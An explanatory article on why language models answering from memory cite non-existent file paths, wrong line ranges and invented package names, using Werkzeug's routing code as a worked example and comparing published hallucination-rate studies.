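# Invented file paths and wrong line numbers when language models answer questions about software libraries from memory

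## What it means to cite code without opening it

People often ask large language models where a software library implements a particular feature. The models often answer with a code citation, which gives a file path and a range of line numbers that a programmer can check. But a model may write the citation without opening the file, in which case the file may not exist or the lines may contain unrelated code.

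A developer might ask a language model, "Where does Werkzeug match a request to a URL rule?" Werkzeug is a Python library that handles web requests for frameworks such as Flask. Developers give it URL rules, which are patterns for web addresses, and it finds the rule that fits each incoming request. For example, a request for `/downloads/42` fits the rule `/downloads/<int:id>`, so Werkzeug returns the number 42 and the label the developer gave that rule. Anyone can check an answer against the public source, but the question is harder than it looks because the code moved in 2022.

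### Where the code is

Werkzeug's source is kept in a repository, the versioned collection of files that makes up a software project. Each time the maintainers record a change, they create a commit, which is a snapshot of every file at that moment. A path or line number can be right for one commit and wrong for another. The file path gives a file's location inside the repository, here `src/werkzeug/routing/map.py`. People usually drop the `src/` because the installed library has no such directory, so a fair check has to accept both forms. The numbers in a line range such as 1859–2047 count every line from the top of the file, including blank lines and comments.

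Python code also has import names, which look much like paths. A module is a unit of code that a program can import by name, usually one file. A package is a published library that users install by name from a registry such as PyPI, so Werkzeug as a whole is a package. Python programmers also call a directory of modules a package, so the term "package directory" is clearer for that meaning.

Pallets, the group that maintains Werkzeug, instructs readers of its *URL Routing* documentation page to import everything related to routing from `werkzeug.routing`. That name could refer to a single file, `werkzeug/routing.py`, which Werkzeug once had, or to the package directory it has now, which contains the modules `converters`, `exceptions`, `map`, `matcher` and `rules`. Someone who knows the import name therefore still doesn't know which file to open.

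In Werkzeug 3.x, the code that matches a request against the routing rules is split across two files. Gemfury's *Werkzeug / routing / map.py*, a copy of the first file on a package-hosting service, contains the class `MapAdapter`. Its `match` method prepares the request's host name and path, then calls the `match` method of `StateMachineMatcher`, a class in `matcher.py` in the same directory. That second method compares them with the rules, and `MapAdapter.match` turns the outcome into a result, a redirect, or an error such as "not found". A full citation would name both files and give the line numbers of both methods at a stated commit.

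### Answering from memory

A model gives a closed-book answer when it uses only its weights, the numbers set during training, with no search, file access or pasted code. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches text, here source code, and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with and without retrieval on 482 Stack Overflow questions about 49 Java projects. Accuracy was about 58 per cent closed-book and about 64 per cent with the best form of retrieval. So a closed-book answer about a repository is often right in substance, and retrieval of that kind helped only modestly. But the study judged answers against the accepted forum answer, which may never mention a file, so a model could do well on this test and still be very bad at giving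 line numbers.

A wrong citation looks like a right one because a language model generates both in the same way. It writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few characters. At every step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. File paths and line numbers are generated this way, like any other text. After `werkzeug/routing/`, for example, `map`, `rules` and `validator` are all plausible. If the model learned the real directory well in training, `map` may get most of the probability. If it learned only how Python projects generally name their files, the probability spreads over several names, and the software still picks one. The user sees the chosen tokens but not their probabilities, and nothing in the procedure checks the finished path or line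 numbers against the actual files.

### Six kinds of error

The bad citations in Arafat (2025), with some additions from Werkzeug's history, fall into six kinds. Arafat, who built a system that answers questions about Python repositories with line-level citations, calls them all "hallucination", as researchers tend to do.

An *invented path* is a file path that exists in no version of the repository. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, answering without retrieval, cited `werkzeug/routing/validator.py`, one of the errors behind Arafat's count of 14 bad answers in 30. The `werkzeug/routing` directory exists but has no file with that name. The name is sensible, and a programmer guessing without seeing the code might well have chosen it.

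The model can also name a real file that is the wrong one. For the Werkzeug question, it might name `werkzeug/routing/__init__.py`, because Python runs this file when a program imports `werkzeug.routing`. *Coverage for … `werkzeug/routing/__init__.py`* (2023), a public report on which lines of code a test run reached, shows that the file imports names from the neighbouring modules and passes them on. Werkzeug also contains two files called `exceptions.py`, so a path that is wrong by one directory level can send the reader to the wrong one. The error for a request that uses the wrong HTTP method (say POST where the rule allows only GET) comes from `werkzeug/exceptions.py`, while the internal signal that no rule matched comes from `werkzeug/routing/exceptions.py`.

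Some citations give a *range past the end of the file*. Arafat reports that Code Llama, a code model from Meta, cited lines 800–850 of `utils.py`, which ends at line 664.

A *misplaced range* is a citation that gives the right file but the wrong lines. *Coverage for … `werkzeug/routing.py`* (2023) prints Werkzeug's older, single-file routing module with line numbers. In that listing, `MapAdapter.match` runs from line 1859 to line 2047. Its neighbour `dispatch`, which calls `match` and hands the result to the application, is on lines 1777–1835. A reader looking for `match` who landed on `dispatch` would see the word "match" and a plausible description, and might not look further.

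How far off a line range must be to count as misplaced is partly a matter of convention. The first 95 lines of `match` (1859–1953) are its signature and a long explanatory text. Its executable code starts at line 1954, and the loop that tries each rule in turn starts at line 1975. A citation of only the first 95 lines would be inside the right method but include none of the matching code. Anyone scoring answers has to decide beforehand whether to accept such a citation.

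A *stale citation* was correct at an earlier commit but is wrong at the one the user asks about. For example, "`werkzeug/routing.py`, lines 1859–2047" was correct for the 2.1 series. According to Pallets' *Changes*, the library's official changelog, version 2.2.0 of 23 July 2022 replaced the loop over all the rules with a router based on a state machine, which works through the address piece by piece. The 2.2 series also had a package directory, `werkzeug/routing/`, in place of the single file. The old path does not exist in the 3.x releases, but it is not an invented path, because the file once existed.

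An *incomplete citation* is correct but leaves out relevant code. `MapAdapter.match` in `werkzeug/routing/map.py` correctly answers the Werkzeug question, but a developer who wants to change how addresses match rules will read the method and find that the comparison happens elsewhere. Arafat describes a similar case, in which the model Mistral cited the routing logic in `map.py` but left out the file that defines the exception. Incomplete citation is the most debatable of the six, since how much an answer has to include depends on what the person wanted to know. For "Where does Werkzeug decide to return a 404 error?", `map.py` alone would be enough.

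The six kinds have different likely sources, and different checks expose them:

| Error | Check that exposes it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented path | Search for the path at every commit | A plausible name built from naming habits |
| Wrong real file | Search the file for the function in question | Right vocabulary, wrong idea of how the code divides into files |
| Range past the end | Count the lines of the file | A number with no tie to the file's length |
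| Misplaced range | Compare with the first and last line of the function | Little or no memory of the function's position |
| Stale citation | Open the same path and lines at earlier commits | Training text from an older version |
| Incomplete citation | Follow the calls and imports that leave the cited code | An answer that stops at the first fitting place |

A checker that has only the newest file list will count `werkzeug/routing.py` and `werkzeug/routing/validator.py` as the same mistake, but they call for different remedies. Training on newer code could replace `routing.py`, which is an old path, with the current one, but `validator.py` has never existed in any version of Werkzeug, so a model could not have learned it from outdated code.

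Line numbers have the same ambiguity. Arafat found GPT-4's ranges off by 50 to 200 lines and attributed this to outdated training data. If outdated data is the whole explanation, each range should match the right code exactly at some earlier commit. A range that matches at no commit is wrong for some other reason, and newer training data may do little to fix it.

Automatic checks also differ in which errors they can catch. Arafat's system extracts every cited range and tests whether it overlaps the code that the system retrieved. This catches invented paths and ranges past the end of a file. Arafat says it would also catch incomplete evidence, but it is unclear how, since the test only examines citations that are in the answer. A closed-book answer has no retrieved code to compare with, so the checker needs the repository itself.

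The errors also waste different amounts of the user's time. A path that doesn't exist fails as soon as someone tries to open it, while a wrong line range that starts at `dispatch` can take up several minutes of a reader's time.

### When assistants answer from memory in 2026

Many assistants can now search the web or read files, so whether an answer is closed-book depends less on the model than on the set-up around it. When a program calls a model through an API, the model has only its weights to go on unless the developer attaches a search tool or includes the code in the request. The same is true of a chat with search switched off. Closed-book answers are harder to notice when the model can use tools but doesn't have to. If it answers a question about a well-known library without using them, the answer is closed-book even though the product offers search.

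Coding agents are programs in which a model issues commands inside a working copy of a repository, and they routinely search for functions and open files. An agent working on a developer's web application can read that application's files, but Werkzeug is usually in the separate directory where Python keeps installed packages. An agent that searches only the project folder won't find it there. It may then cite the project's files from what it has read and Werkzeug's from memory, in the same answer and the same format.

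Web search doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because the page it finds may lack the file path or line numbers. A model that fetched the Pallets documentation page would get the import name but would still have to supply the file and line numbers from memory. Gemfury's copy of `map.py` would give it the right file, but the page prints no line numbers, so the model would have to count several hundred lines or guess. The coverage report on the old `routing.py` does print line numbers. It dates from 26 March 2023, eight months after the release of version 2.2.0, but a model that relied on it would produce an outdated citation from a real source.

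Many interfaces show the searches a model ran and the files it opened. That record is a more reliable guide to where a citation came from than the product's name. If `map.py` isn't among the opened files, the line numbers came from memory or from another web page.

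## How file paths enter a model and how it composes one

A source file rarely contains its own path. Werkzeug's `map.py`, for example, doesn't include its location, `src/werkzeug/routing/`. A model trained only on the contents of files could reproduce this code almost exactly and still be unable to identify which file it came from. It can learn the path only if the people who prepare the training data put it before the file's contents, or if the path appears in other text that mentions files, such as error messages and bug reports.

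### Labels in front of the code

During training, a model reads long stretches of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The training software measures the error in these predictions, called the loss, and changes the weights to lower it. To train a model on a repository, developers first have to combine its tree of files into one text and decide whether to include the file names. ByteDance's Seed team notes in *Seed-Coder* (2025) that the makers of the leading proprietary models disclose very little about their training data, so the known formats come from models with published weights.

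The older formats differ mainly in how often they show the path. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper from the open research collaboration BigCode, describes the project's first format, which put the repository name, the file name and the number of stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) before the code. Each was included independently with a probability of 0.2, so that the model would also learn to work without them. About one file in 25 therefore had both its repository name and its file name. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), BigCode raised the probability to one half and grouped files from the same repository together. For Werkzeug, the text would begin with a marker for the repository name, then `pallets/werkzeug`, a marker that separates files, `src/werkzeug/routing/map.py`, a line break and the code. The next separator and path would come immediately after the code.

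According to *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote each file's path in a comment at the top of the file instead of using such markers, and placed each file after the ones it depends on. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, used markers, with the repository name once at the start and then a separator, a path and the content for each file. They trained on whole repositories in a late stage of about 300 billion tokens, after 5.2 trillion tokens of individual files.

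Two reports from 2026 describe current practice. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, kept the markers of Qwen2.5-Coder, tried several other layouts, and expanded the repository data to about 600 billion tokens. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe how NVIDIA prepared data for its Nemotron 3.5 models. Each file starts with a header that gives the repository name and the path, but they exclude the header from the loss, so the model can use the path to predict the code below but isn't trained to predict the path itself. Developers exclude text from the loss when they don't want a model to imitate it, as with hashes and repeated delimiters. Excluding the path doesn't hurt code completion, because the editor already knows which file is open, but it removes training that would help the model tell someone where a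 function is.

Nemotron may still have learned file paths, because this data belongs to a middle stage of training, and Singhal and colleagues say that the earlier and much larger stage typically excludes nothing from the loss. But they also remove every repository in SWE-bench, a test for coding agents, to keep the test fair. Those repositories include Django, one of the libraries people are most likely to ask about.

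The order of the text also matters, because in all these formats the path comes before the code. The model therefore learns to predict code from a path, whereas a user's question requires it to predict a path from a description of the code. When the developers include the path in the loss, the model also practices predicting paths, but from the repository name and whichever files came before. That ought to teach it which names occur together in a directory more directly than it teaches what each file does.

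Long files may also have been a problem for the older models. BigCode trained StarCoder2 mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Werkzeug's old `routing.py`, at over 2,000 lines, would have filled several of these, and only the first would have included the path unless the software repeated it. The two 2026 recipes use sequences of about 260,000 tokens, enough for many whole repositories.

How much the layout affects recall of paths is an open question. *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion* (Sapronov and Glukhov, 2025) compared several ways of arranging repository files while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that they gave similarly good results. But it measured code completion, where the model has the surrounding project in its context, so the results might not reveal whether a layout helped the model remember paths.

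### Paths that programmers write themselves

Models probably learn much of where code is located from text that refers to it, most commonly import statements. Many web projects contain a line such as `from werkzeug.routing import Map`. Replacing the dots with slashes gives the directory, `werkzeug/routing`, but not the name of the file in it that defines `Map`.

When a Python program fails, it prints a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the failure with the path, line number and function name for each. Programmers paste tracebacks into bug reports and forum questions, next to a description of what went wrong, and BigCode trained StarCoder2 on both GitHub issues and Stack Overflow. Tracebacks show the paths of the installed library, which helps explain why a model may leave out the `src/` that appears in the repository's paths.

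Diffs, the records of what a commit changed, give the path of every changed file and often come with an explanation. BigCode's format for pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers review) starts with the title and description and then gives each file's path and code. A user's question follows the same order, first describing what the code should do and then asking where it is.

*Seed-Coder* trained a model on 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories to predict, from the commit message, which files each commit modified and how. The input also contained the repository's README, its directory structure and the five files that best matched by keyword, so the model can learn to pick a path from a list. Singhal and colleagues likewise put the file tree into the input of their pull-request data. An agent that has just listed a directory needs this skill, but a model answering from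 memory has no list, and it is unclear how much this training helps it.

### One piece at a time

Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole path, given a question *q*, is a product:

$$P(\text{path} \mid q) = P(\text{library} \mid q) \times P(\text{directory} \mid q, \text{library}) \times P(\text{file name} \mid q, \text{library}, \text{directory}) \times P(\text{extension} \mid \ldots)$$

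At each step in writing a path, patterns in the model's weights raise the probability of some continuations. Some of these patterns come from training text that contained the path or parts of it, and others come from how thousands of other projects name their files.

Take `werkzeug/routing/validator.py`, the invented path from Arafat's study. The library name is easy, since the user normally supplies it. The directory is easy as well. The import name `werkzeug.routing` is common in the training text, and "routing" is also what most programmers would call a directory with this job, so memory and convention agree. (After `routing`, a model may also write `.py`, which gives the old single file. There the competition is between two real paths from different versions.)

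The two influences favour different file names. The real modules in the directory are `converters`, `exceptions`, `map`, `matcher` and `rules`, and user code rarely needs to mention most of them. Convention favours other names. Django has a file called `validators.py`, and so do other libraries that check user input. Werkzeug's code for checking whether part of an address is a whole number is in `converters.py`, which is a less obvious name for it. If the model remembers the directory poorly, it can write `validator` instead.

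Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives `map` a probability of 40 per cent, `rules` 20 and `matcher` 10, and spreads the remaining 30 over a dozen names that don't exist, none of them above 5 per cent. Software that picks names in proportion to these probabilities will produce a non-existent file in three answers out of ten. Software that always picks the most probable name will write `map` every time. That setting helps only when the most probable name belongs to a real file. If naming conventions make `validator` the most probable name and no such file exists, the model will give the same wrong path at every attempt, and the user may take the repetition as a sign that the model knows the library.

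A path can go wrong partway through a word. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split `validator` into `valid` and `ator`. No file in the directory starts with `valid`, so once the model writes that token, every possible ending is wrong. The remaining tokens are still easy to predict, because `ator` is a natural ending and `.py` is almost certain in a Python library. A path can thus contain one token with a very low probability surrounded by tokens with high probabilities. Models that reason at length before answering can list several candidates and discard some, but without access to the files they evaluate the candidates with the same weights that produced them.

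Arafat's other examples fit this account. ChatGPT, without retrieval, cited a non-existent `auth/validator.py`. Six small open models did have retrieved code in their input, yet one response cited lines 123–145 of `routing/validator.py`, and another referred to a `utils/helpers.py` that didn't exist. Many projects use these names. A few examples picked by one author can't establish how often convention causes such errors, though it would be odd for errors in memory alone to produce `validator.py` under two different directories.

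A model can also get a path right by following common naming conventions. Click, a Python library for command-line programs, keeps much of its code in `core.py` and also has a `types.py`, so a model that knew nothing about Click could guess both names. When a file name is common, a correct path is therefore weak evidence that the model remembered it.

### Frequent and rare names

If memory and convention compete to determine the path a model writes, the model should be right more often about files that its training text mentions often. The best evidence comes from a related problem, API calls. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2,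 the public code collection behind StarCoder2, and grouped the functions into those with up to 10 occurrences, 11 to 100, and more than 100. They scored each answer by checking whether the model's call fitted the function's documented list of arguments.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote a valid call for 94 per cent of the frequent functions, 79 per cent of the middle group and 39 per cent of the rare ones. All twelve models tested showed the same decline. The larger ones needed fewer examples. The 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder scored 90 per cent on frequent functions, compared with 79 per cent for the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but the gap was much wider in the middle group, at 70 per cent compared with 23. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date. The decline probably now starts at rarer functions, but it probably hasn't disappeared.

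The figures also count calls with the right function but the wrong arguments as failures, and these seem to have been common. When Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2's smallest version the correct function name, valid calls rose only from 42 to 53 per cent. Adding the list of arguments raised them to 87 per cent. A file path has no arguments, so the gap between popular and obscure paths could be smaller than the gap between popular and obscure calls. On the other hand, programmers have to write a function's name whenever they use it, but they can use a library for years without writing the path of any file in it.

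A popular library exists in thousands of copies, because people fork it or copy it into their own projects, but model developers remove duplicates before training. *Seed-Coder* cut its raw code by about 98 per cent by removing exact and near duplicates and checking for syntax errors. After such a step, the source of a popular library, and so its file paths, may occur hardly more often than that of an obscure one. The popular library still appears more often in related text, such as tracebacks, issues and pull requests. *Seed-Coder* took commits only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks and 100 commits, and Singhal and colleagues took pull requests from those with at least ten stars.

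How often a file's path appears online probably varies widely within one library too. An unhandled error in a request to a Flask application normally prints a traceback that runs through `flask/app.py`, so that path is all over the web. Werkzeug's `matcher.py` runs on every request, but it appears in a traceback only if an error occurs while its code is running, so its path can be nearly absent from what people write about the library.

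### Teaching a model a file tree

An experiment by Yanuganti, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs*, suggests that weights can store file paths, even though models often remember them poorly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by training it further to read a question about a repository and list the relevant files. They made a separate model for each of five Python projects, leaving the original weights fixed and training an add-on of about 30 million weights.

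Yanuganti and colleagues had no large collection of real questions, so they had a Qwen model write questions along with the file paths that answer them. They gave the model various views of each repository, such as the full text of one file, the folder tree, or a list of functions with the first lines of their documentation. They held back about a fifth of the questions for testing and counted an answer as an exact match if it named all the right files and no others.

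| Project | Python files | Training questions | Questions per file | Exact match (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 61 | 2,530 | 41 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| Flask | 94 | 2,665 | 28 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Jinja | 63 | 1,807 | 29 | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| FastAPI | 1,016 | 293 | 0.3 | 52.7 | 78.4 |
| PyTorch | 3,940 | 27,031 | 7 | 47.9 | 59.0 |

For the three small projects, recall is the average share of the right files that the model found. For PyTorch, the paper describes it as the share of questions for which the model found at least one right file. That measure is more lenient, so the drop in recall may be larger than it looks. The questions per file come from dividing the two columns before it. The small projects may have had fewer in practice, because the best results came from leaving out most of the questions written from single files. With those included, the Flask model learned that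 the answer is usually one file, and its exact matches fell to 37 per cent.

Yanuganti and colleagues report no invented paths and credit an explicit list of files in the model's input. But their template for the user's message contains only the question, and the average input for PyTorch was about 142 tokens, which is too short to hold 3,940 paths or even a useful summary of them. Elsewhere they write that the model learned the file names implicitly in training, which is much more plausible. If so, the experiment is close to a closed-book test, and it shows that a small add-on to a small model can store the file tree of a project like Click and connect most questions to the right place in it.

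The test was easy in some respects. The same model wrote the training and test questions from the same files, and with dozens of questions per file, many test questions must have resembled ones Qwen3-8B had seen in training. The paper also gives no score for Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, which matters especially for FastAPI. Qwen3-8B reached 53 per cent there with fewer than one training question for every three files, so it may have known part of the answer beforehand, or the questions may have concentrated on a few files.

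On PyTorch, the model missed every relevant file in about four questions out of ten. Many PyTorch questions had three or four files as their answer, spread over distant parts of the project, and the model often named the main file but left out a helper. It seemed to have learned very little about some parts of PyTorch, and for these it guessed a single file. Another error was adding a file on a related subject, as the Flask model did when it gave `json/tag.py` along with the correct `json/provider.py`. The size of the project can't explain all the errors, because PyTorch also had far fewer questions per file than the small projects, and none from the method that covers individual functions in most detail. Unlike `validator.py`, the wrong paths in these answers exist. Training on a closed set of names appears to have made the model less likely to invent paths that follow naming conventions,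 but choosing among real files remained difficult.

A model trained this way reflects one snapshot of one repository. Yanuganti and colleagues didn't test it on later versions, but they expect it to suggest old paths for files that have moved and to miss new files. They propose checking its answers against the current code. The alternative is to retrain the model. Training on PyTorch took 76.5 hours on two A100 GPUs, whereas an ordinary file search finds a new file as soon as it is in the repository.

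## How often models name packages that do not exist

Arafat's 30 questions are too few to show how often models invent file paths, and Yanuganti and colleagues tested models that they had trained on one project each. Researchers have far more evidence about package names. PyPI publishes a complete list of its Python packages, and npm does the same for JavaScript, so researchers can check millions of names from models' answers. Security researchers study invented names because an attacker can register one and publish malicious code under it for developers to install.

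### From an answer to a count

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the study that later work uses as its baseline, *We Have a Package for You!* For each of two languages, Python and JavaScript, they gathered about 9,600 popular Stack Overflow questions and a similar number of tasks that a Llama 2 model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. One task was to write code that adds rate limiting to a Flask application. They ran 16 models on the Python prompts and 14 of them on the JavaScript prompts, which produced 576,000 answers.

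The next step is to extract the package names from the answers. An install command such as `pip install flask` contains a package name, but an import statement contains a module name, and the two can differ. For example, programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. Two packages can also contain modules with the same name, so an import statement isn't always enough to identify the package the code needs.

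Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements. They took names from install commands, which appeared in only 7 per cent of the output, and got the rest by separately asking the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They then compared every name with lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024 and counted a name as invented if it was missing.

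The date when researchers list the registered packages matters because registries keep growing. If someone registers an invented name before then, the researchers count it as real. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for this reason.

### The 2024 baseline

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7 per cent of those mentions were of packages that didn't exist, covering 205,474 distinct invented names. The overall rate mostly reflects the 13 open models among the 16 tested, which averaged 21.7 per cent. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2 per cent. In Python, rates ranged from 3.59 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12 per cent for the smallest Code Llama model.

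Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. This fits the earlier account of file paths, in which a model repeats a wrong name if that name is the most probable one.

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one, but models still invented many package names. The OpenAI models invented only slightly more names at a temperature of 1 than at 0, but the rate rose sharply above 1. At the maximum of 2, it reached 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4. Open models allow even higher temperatures, at which they produced more invented names than real ones. The rate also rose slightly with settings that exclude improbable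 tokens.

Most of the invented names weren't misspellings. Only 13 per cent of the distinct Python names were within two character edits of a real package, and nearly half were at least six edits away. About 9 per cent were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python, and just 0.17 per cent were packages that used to be on PyPI.

### Frontier models in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Each model answered about 40,000 prompts once, without retrieval, for a total of 199,840 answers. Churilov published the first results in May and replaced all the rates in November after rechecking the names. The table gives the November figures.

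| Model | Python names invented (%) | JavaScript names invented (%) | All names invented (%) | Answers with an invented name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

The rates are close together, and the differences among the last three models in the fourth column are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of its package names, but the smallest share of its answers contained an invented name because it refused or returned no usable code for 32 per cent of the prompts. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at a higher setting.

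The clearest change since 2024 is that an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performs about as well as the commercial ones, though it is far larger than the open models Spracklen and colleagues tested. In 2024, models invented more package names in JavaScript than in Python, but all five of the newer models invent more in Python.

It is less clear whether the best models have improved. All five newer models named nonexistent packages more often than GPT-4 Turbo in Python, but less often in JavaScript. Churilov concludes that Claude Haiku, at 3.63 per cent, is practically level with GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59 per cent, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure is for Python alone. Its rate for JavaScript was 4.00 per cent.

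Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies extracted names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. In the other study, less than 2 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's Python names came from install commands, and the rest came from answers to the follow-up questions. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

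Tasks written from package descriptions led to more invented names (about 5 per cent) than questions from Stack Overflow (2 to 3 per cent). Churilov suggests this is because artificial tasks differ more from the training text. Another possible reason is that each of these tasks describes what one package does, so a model that hasn't learned the package's name has to guess it. Questions about where a library implements a feature are similarly specific.

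104 of the invented names came from all five models, and 54 of these were a single edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the causes are tutorials that refer to packages by informal names and naming conventions that models apply too widely. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like the names of npm packages. Ember includes these modules in its main package, but models tell users to install them separately.

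### Correct code that looks like an invention

Churilov's revision lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku, it removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions. Of the 296, 189 were correct imports of real packages whose module and package names differ, and another 51 were packages that already existed but were missing from the older lists. The Python figures probably still include some correct imports, because the table that matches modules to packages covers only about 1,157 names.

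For the revision, Churilov looked up each name in two ways and repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. By November, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, so a plain lookup that month would have counted them as real.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study, shows how large such counting errors can get. Raj and Sahu built a detector for invented Python packages and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The first version mistook `nn` and `optim`, which are parts of PyTorch, for packages, and picked up words such as "github" from ordinary sentences. It still flagged a name after retries in 79 per cent of runs. With better extraction and a table of 24 import names, this fell to about 30 per cent. The prompts also changed somewhat between versions, but much of the apparent invention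 came from the detector's mistakes.

Half of the names that the final version of the detector flagged exist on PyPI. It flagged them because details such as the number of maintainers looked suspicious. The most common was `pil`, followed by `faiss`. Programmers correctly import these names when they use the packages Pillow and `faiss-cpu`, so they are mistakes only if the model told the user to install packages by those names. In that case they resemble a citation of the wrong real file, which a check for existence can't catch.

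*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler error. Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and aren't on PyPI, so a check against PyPI alone counts them as invented. In the paper's data, this mistake would have raised the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent. Churilov looked for the same error and found none, so its effect on other studies depends on how they extracted package names.

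### Small models and two kinds of average

Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 tasks in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust), asked for a list of useful packages, and compared the names with registry lists from 4 March 2026.

They averaged the results in two ways. Suppose a model gives $n_i$ names in response to prompt $i$, of which $h_i$ are invented, and there are $N$ prompts:

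$$\text{rate per package} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{rate per prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{n_i}$$

If a model answers one prompt with two real package names and another with 18 names, nine of them invented, the rate per package is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. The rate per prompt is the average of 0 and 50 per cent, or 25 per cent. Long lists count for more in the rate per package, while the rate per prompt gives every prompt the same weight. Djire and colleagues count an empty answer as zero in the rate per prompt.

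| Model | Rate per package (%) | Rate per prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 39.2 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.2 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 26.5 |

Djire and colleagues conclude that larger models invent much less, which the rate per package supports better than the rate per prompt. From the smaller to the larger model in each family, the rate per package falls by 18 to 20 points, but the rate per prompt falls by only about 6 points for Gemma and Qwen and by less than 2 for DeepSeek. The smallest DeepSeek model averaged less than one name per prompt on the Ruby tasks, so some of its answers must have been empty. These empty answers lowered its rate per prompt without making it more useful.

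Long lists also affect the ranking of languages. Across all eight models, the rate of invented names per package was 25 per cent in Python, 28 in JavaScript, 38 in Ruby and 44 in Rust. But the smaller Qwen model produced more than half of the invented Rust names. Without it, the rate falls to 33 per cent for Rust and 35 for Ruby, so Ruby has the highest rate of the four.

For someone who asks a single question, the most useful figure is the share of answers that contain an invented name, which is in the last column of Churilov's table. Answers about where code is located usually cite only one or two files, so the two averages should be closer for those answers, unless a model lists many candidates. All of these rates are for ordinary requests. Rates were generally much higher when the prompt mentioned a fictitious package.

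### Modules mistaken for Rust packages

Published Rust packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, collected 48,494 references to crates from code by six models and couldn't find 22.23 per cent of them on their lists of real crates. The rates ranged from 16.18 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90 per cent for Claude 4 Opus. Model size seemed to make no difference, as Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.41 per cent with half a billion parameters and 20.07 per cent with 32 billion. Temperature had no clear effect either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Rust.

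The way Zheng and colleagues extracted names may be a better explanation. In Rust code, `tokio::spawn` calls a function from the crate `tokio`, and their extraction software treats the word before the colons as a crate. But `thread::spawn` has the same form and calls a function from Rust's standard library. It is correct code if `use std::thread` appears earlier in the file. Zheng and colleagues describe no check for that line and acknowledge that their software may mistake other identifiers for crates.

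About 45 per cent of their supposed inventions were real modules, and the most frequent was `thread`. They interpret these as the model confusing a module with a crate, but some were probably correct code. The ten most frequent names also include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`, which are Rust type names with a stray "t" in front. This looks like an extraction error, perhaps from tab characters. If much of the count is ordinary code, that could explain why model size and temperature hardly changed it. Djire and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for lists of crates, and in their data the larger model in each family had a lower rate of invented names per package in Rust.

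### From packages to files

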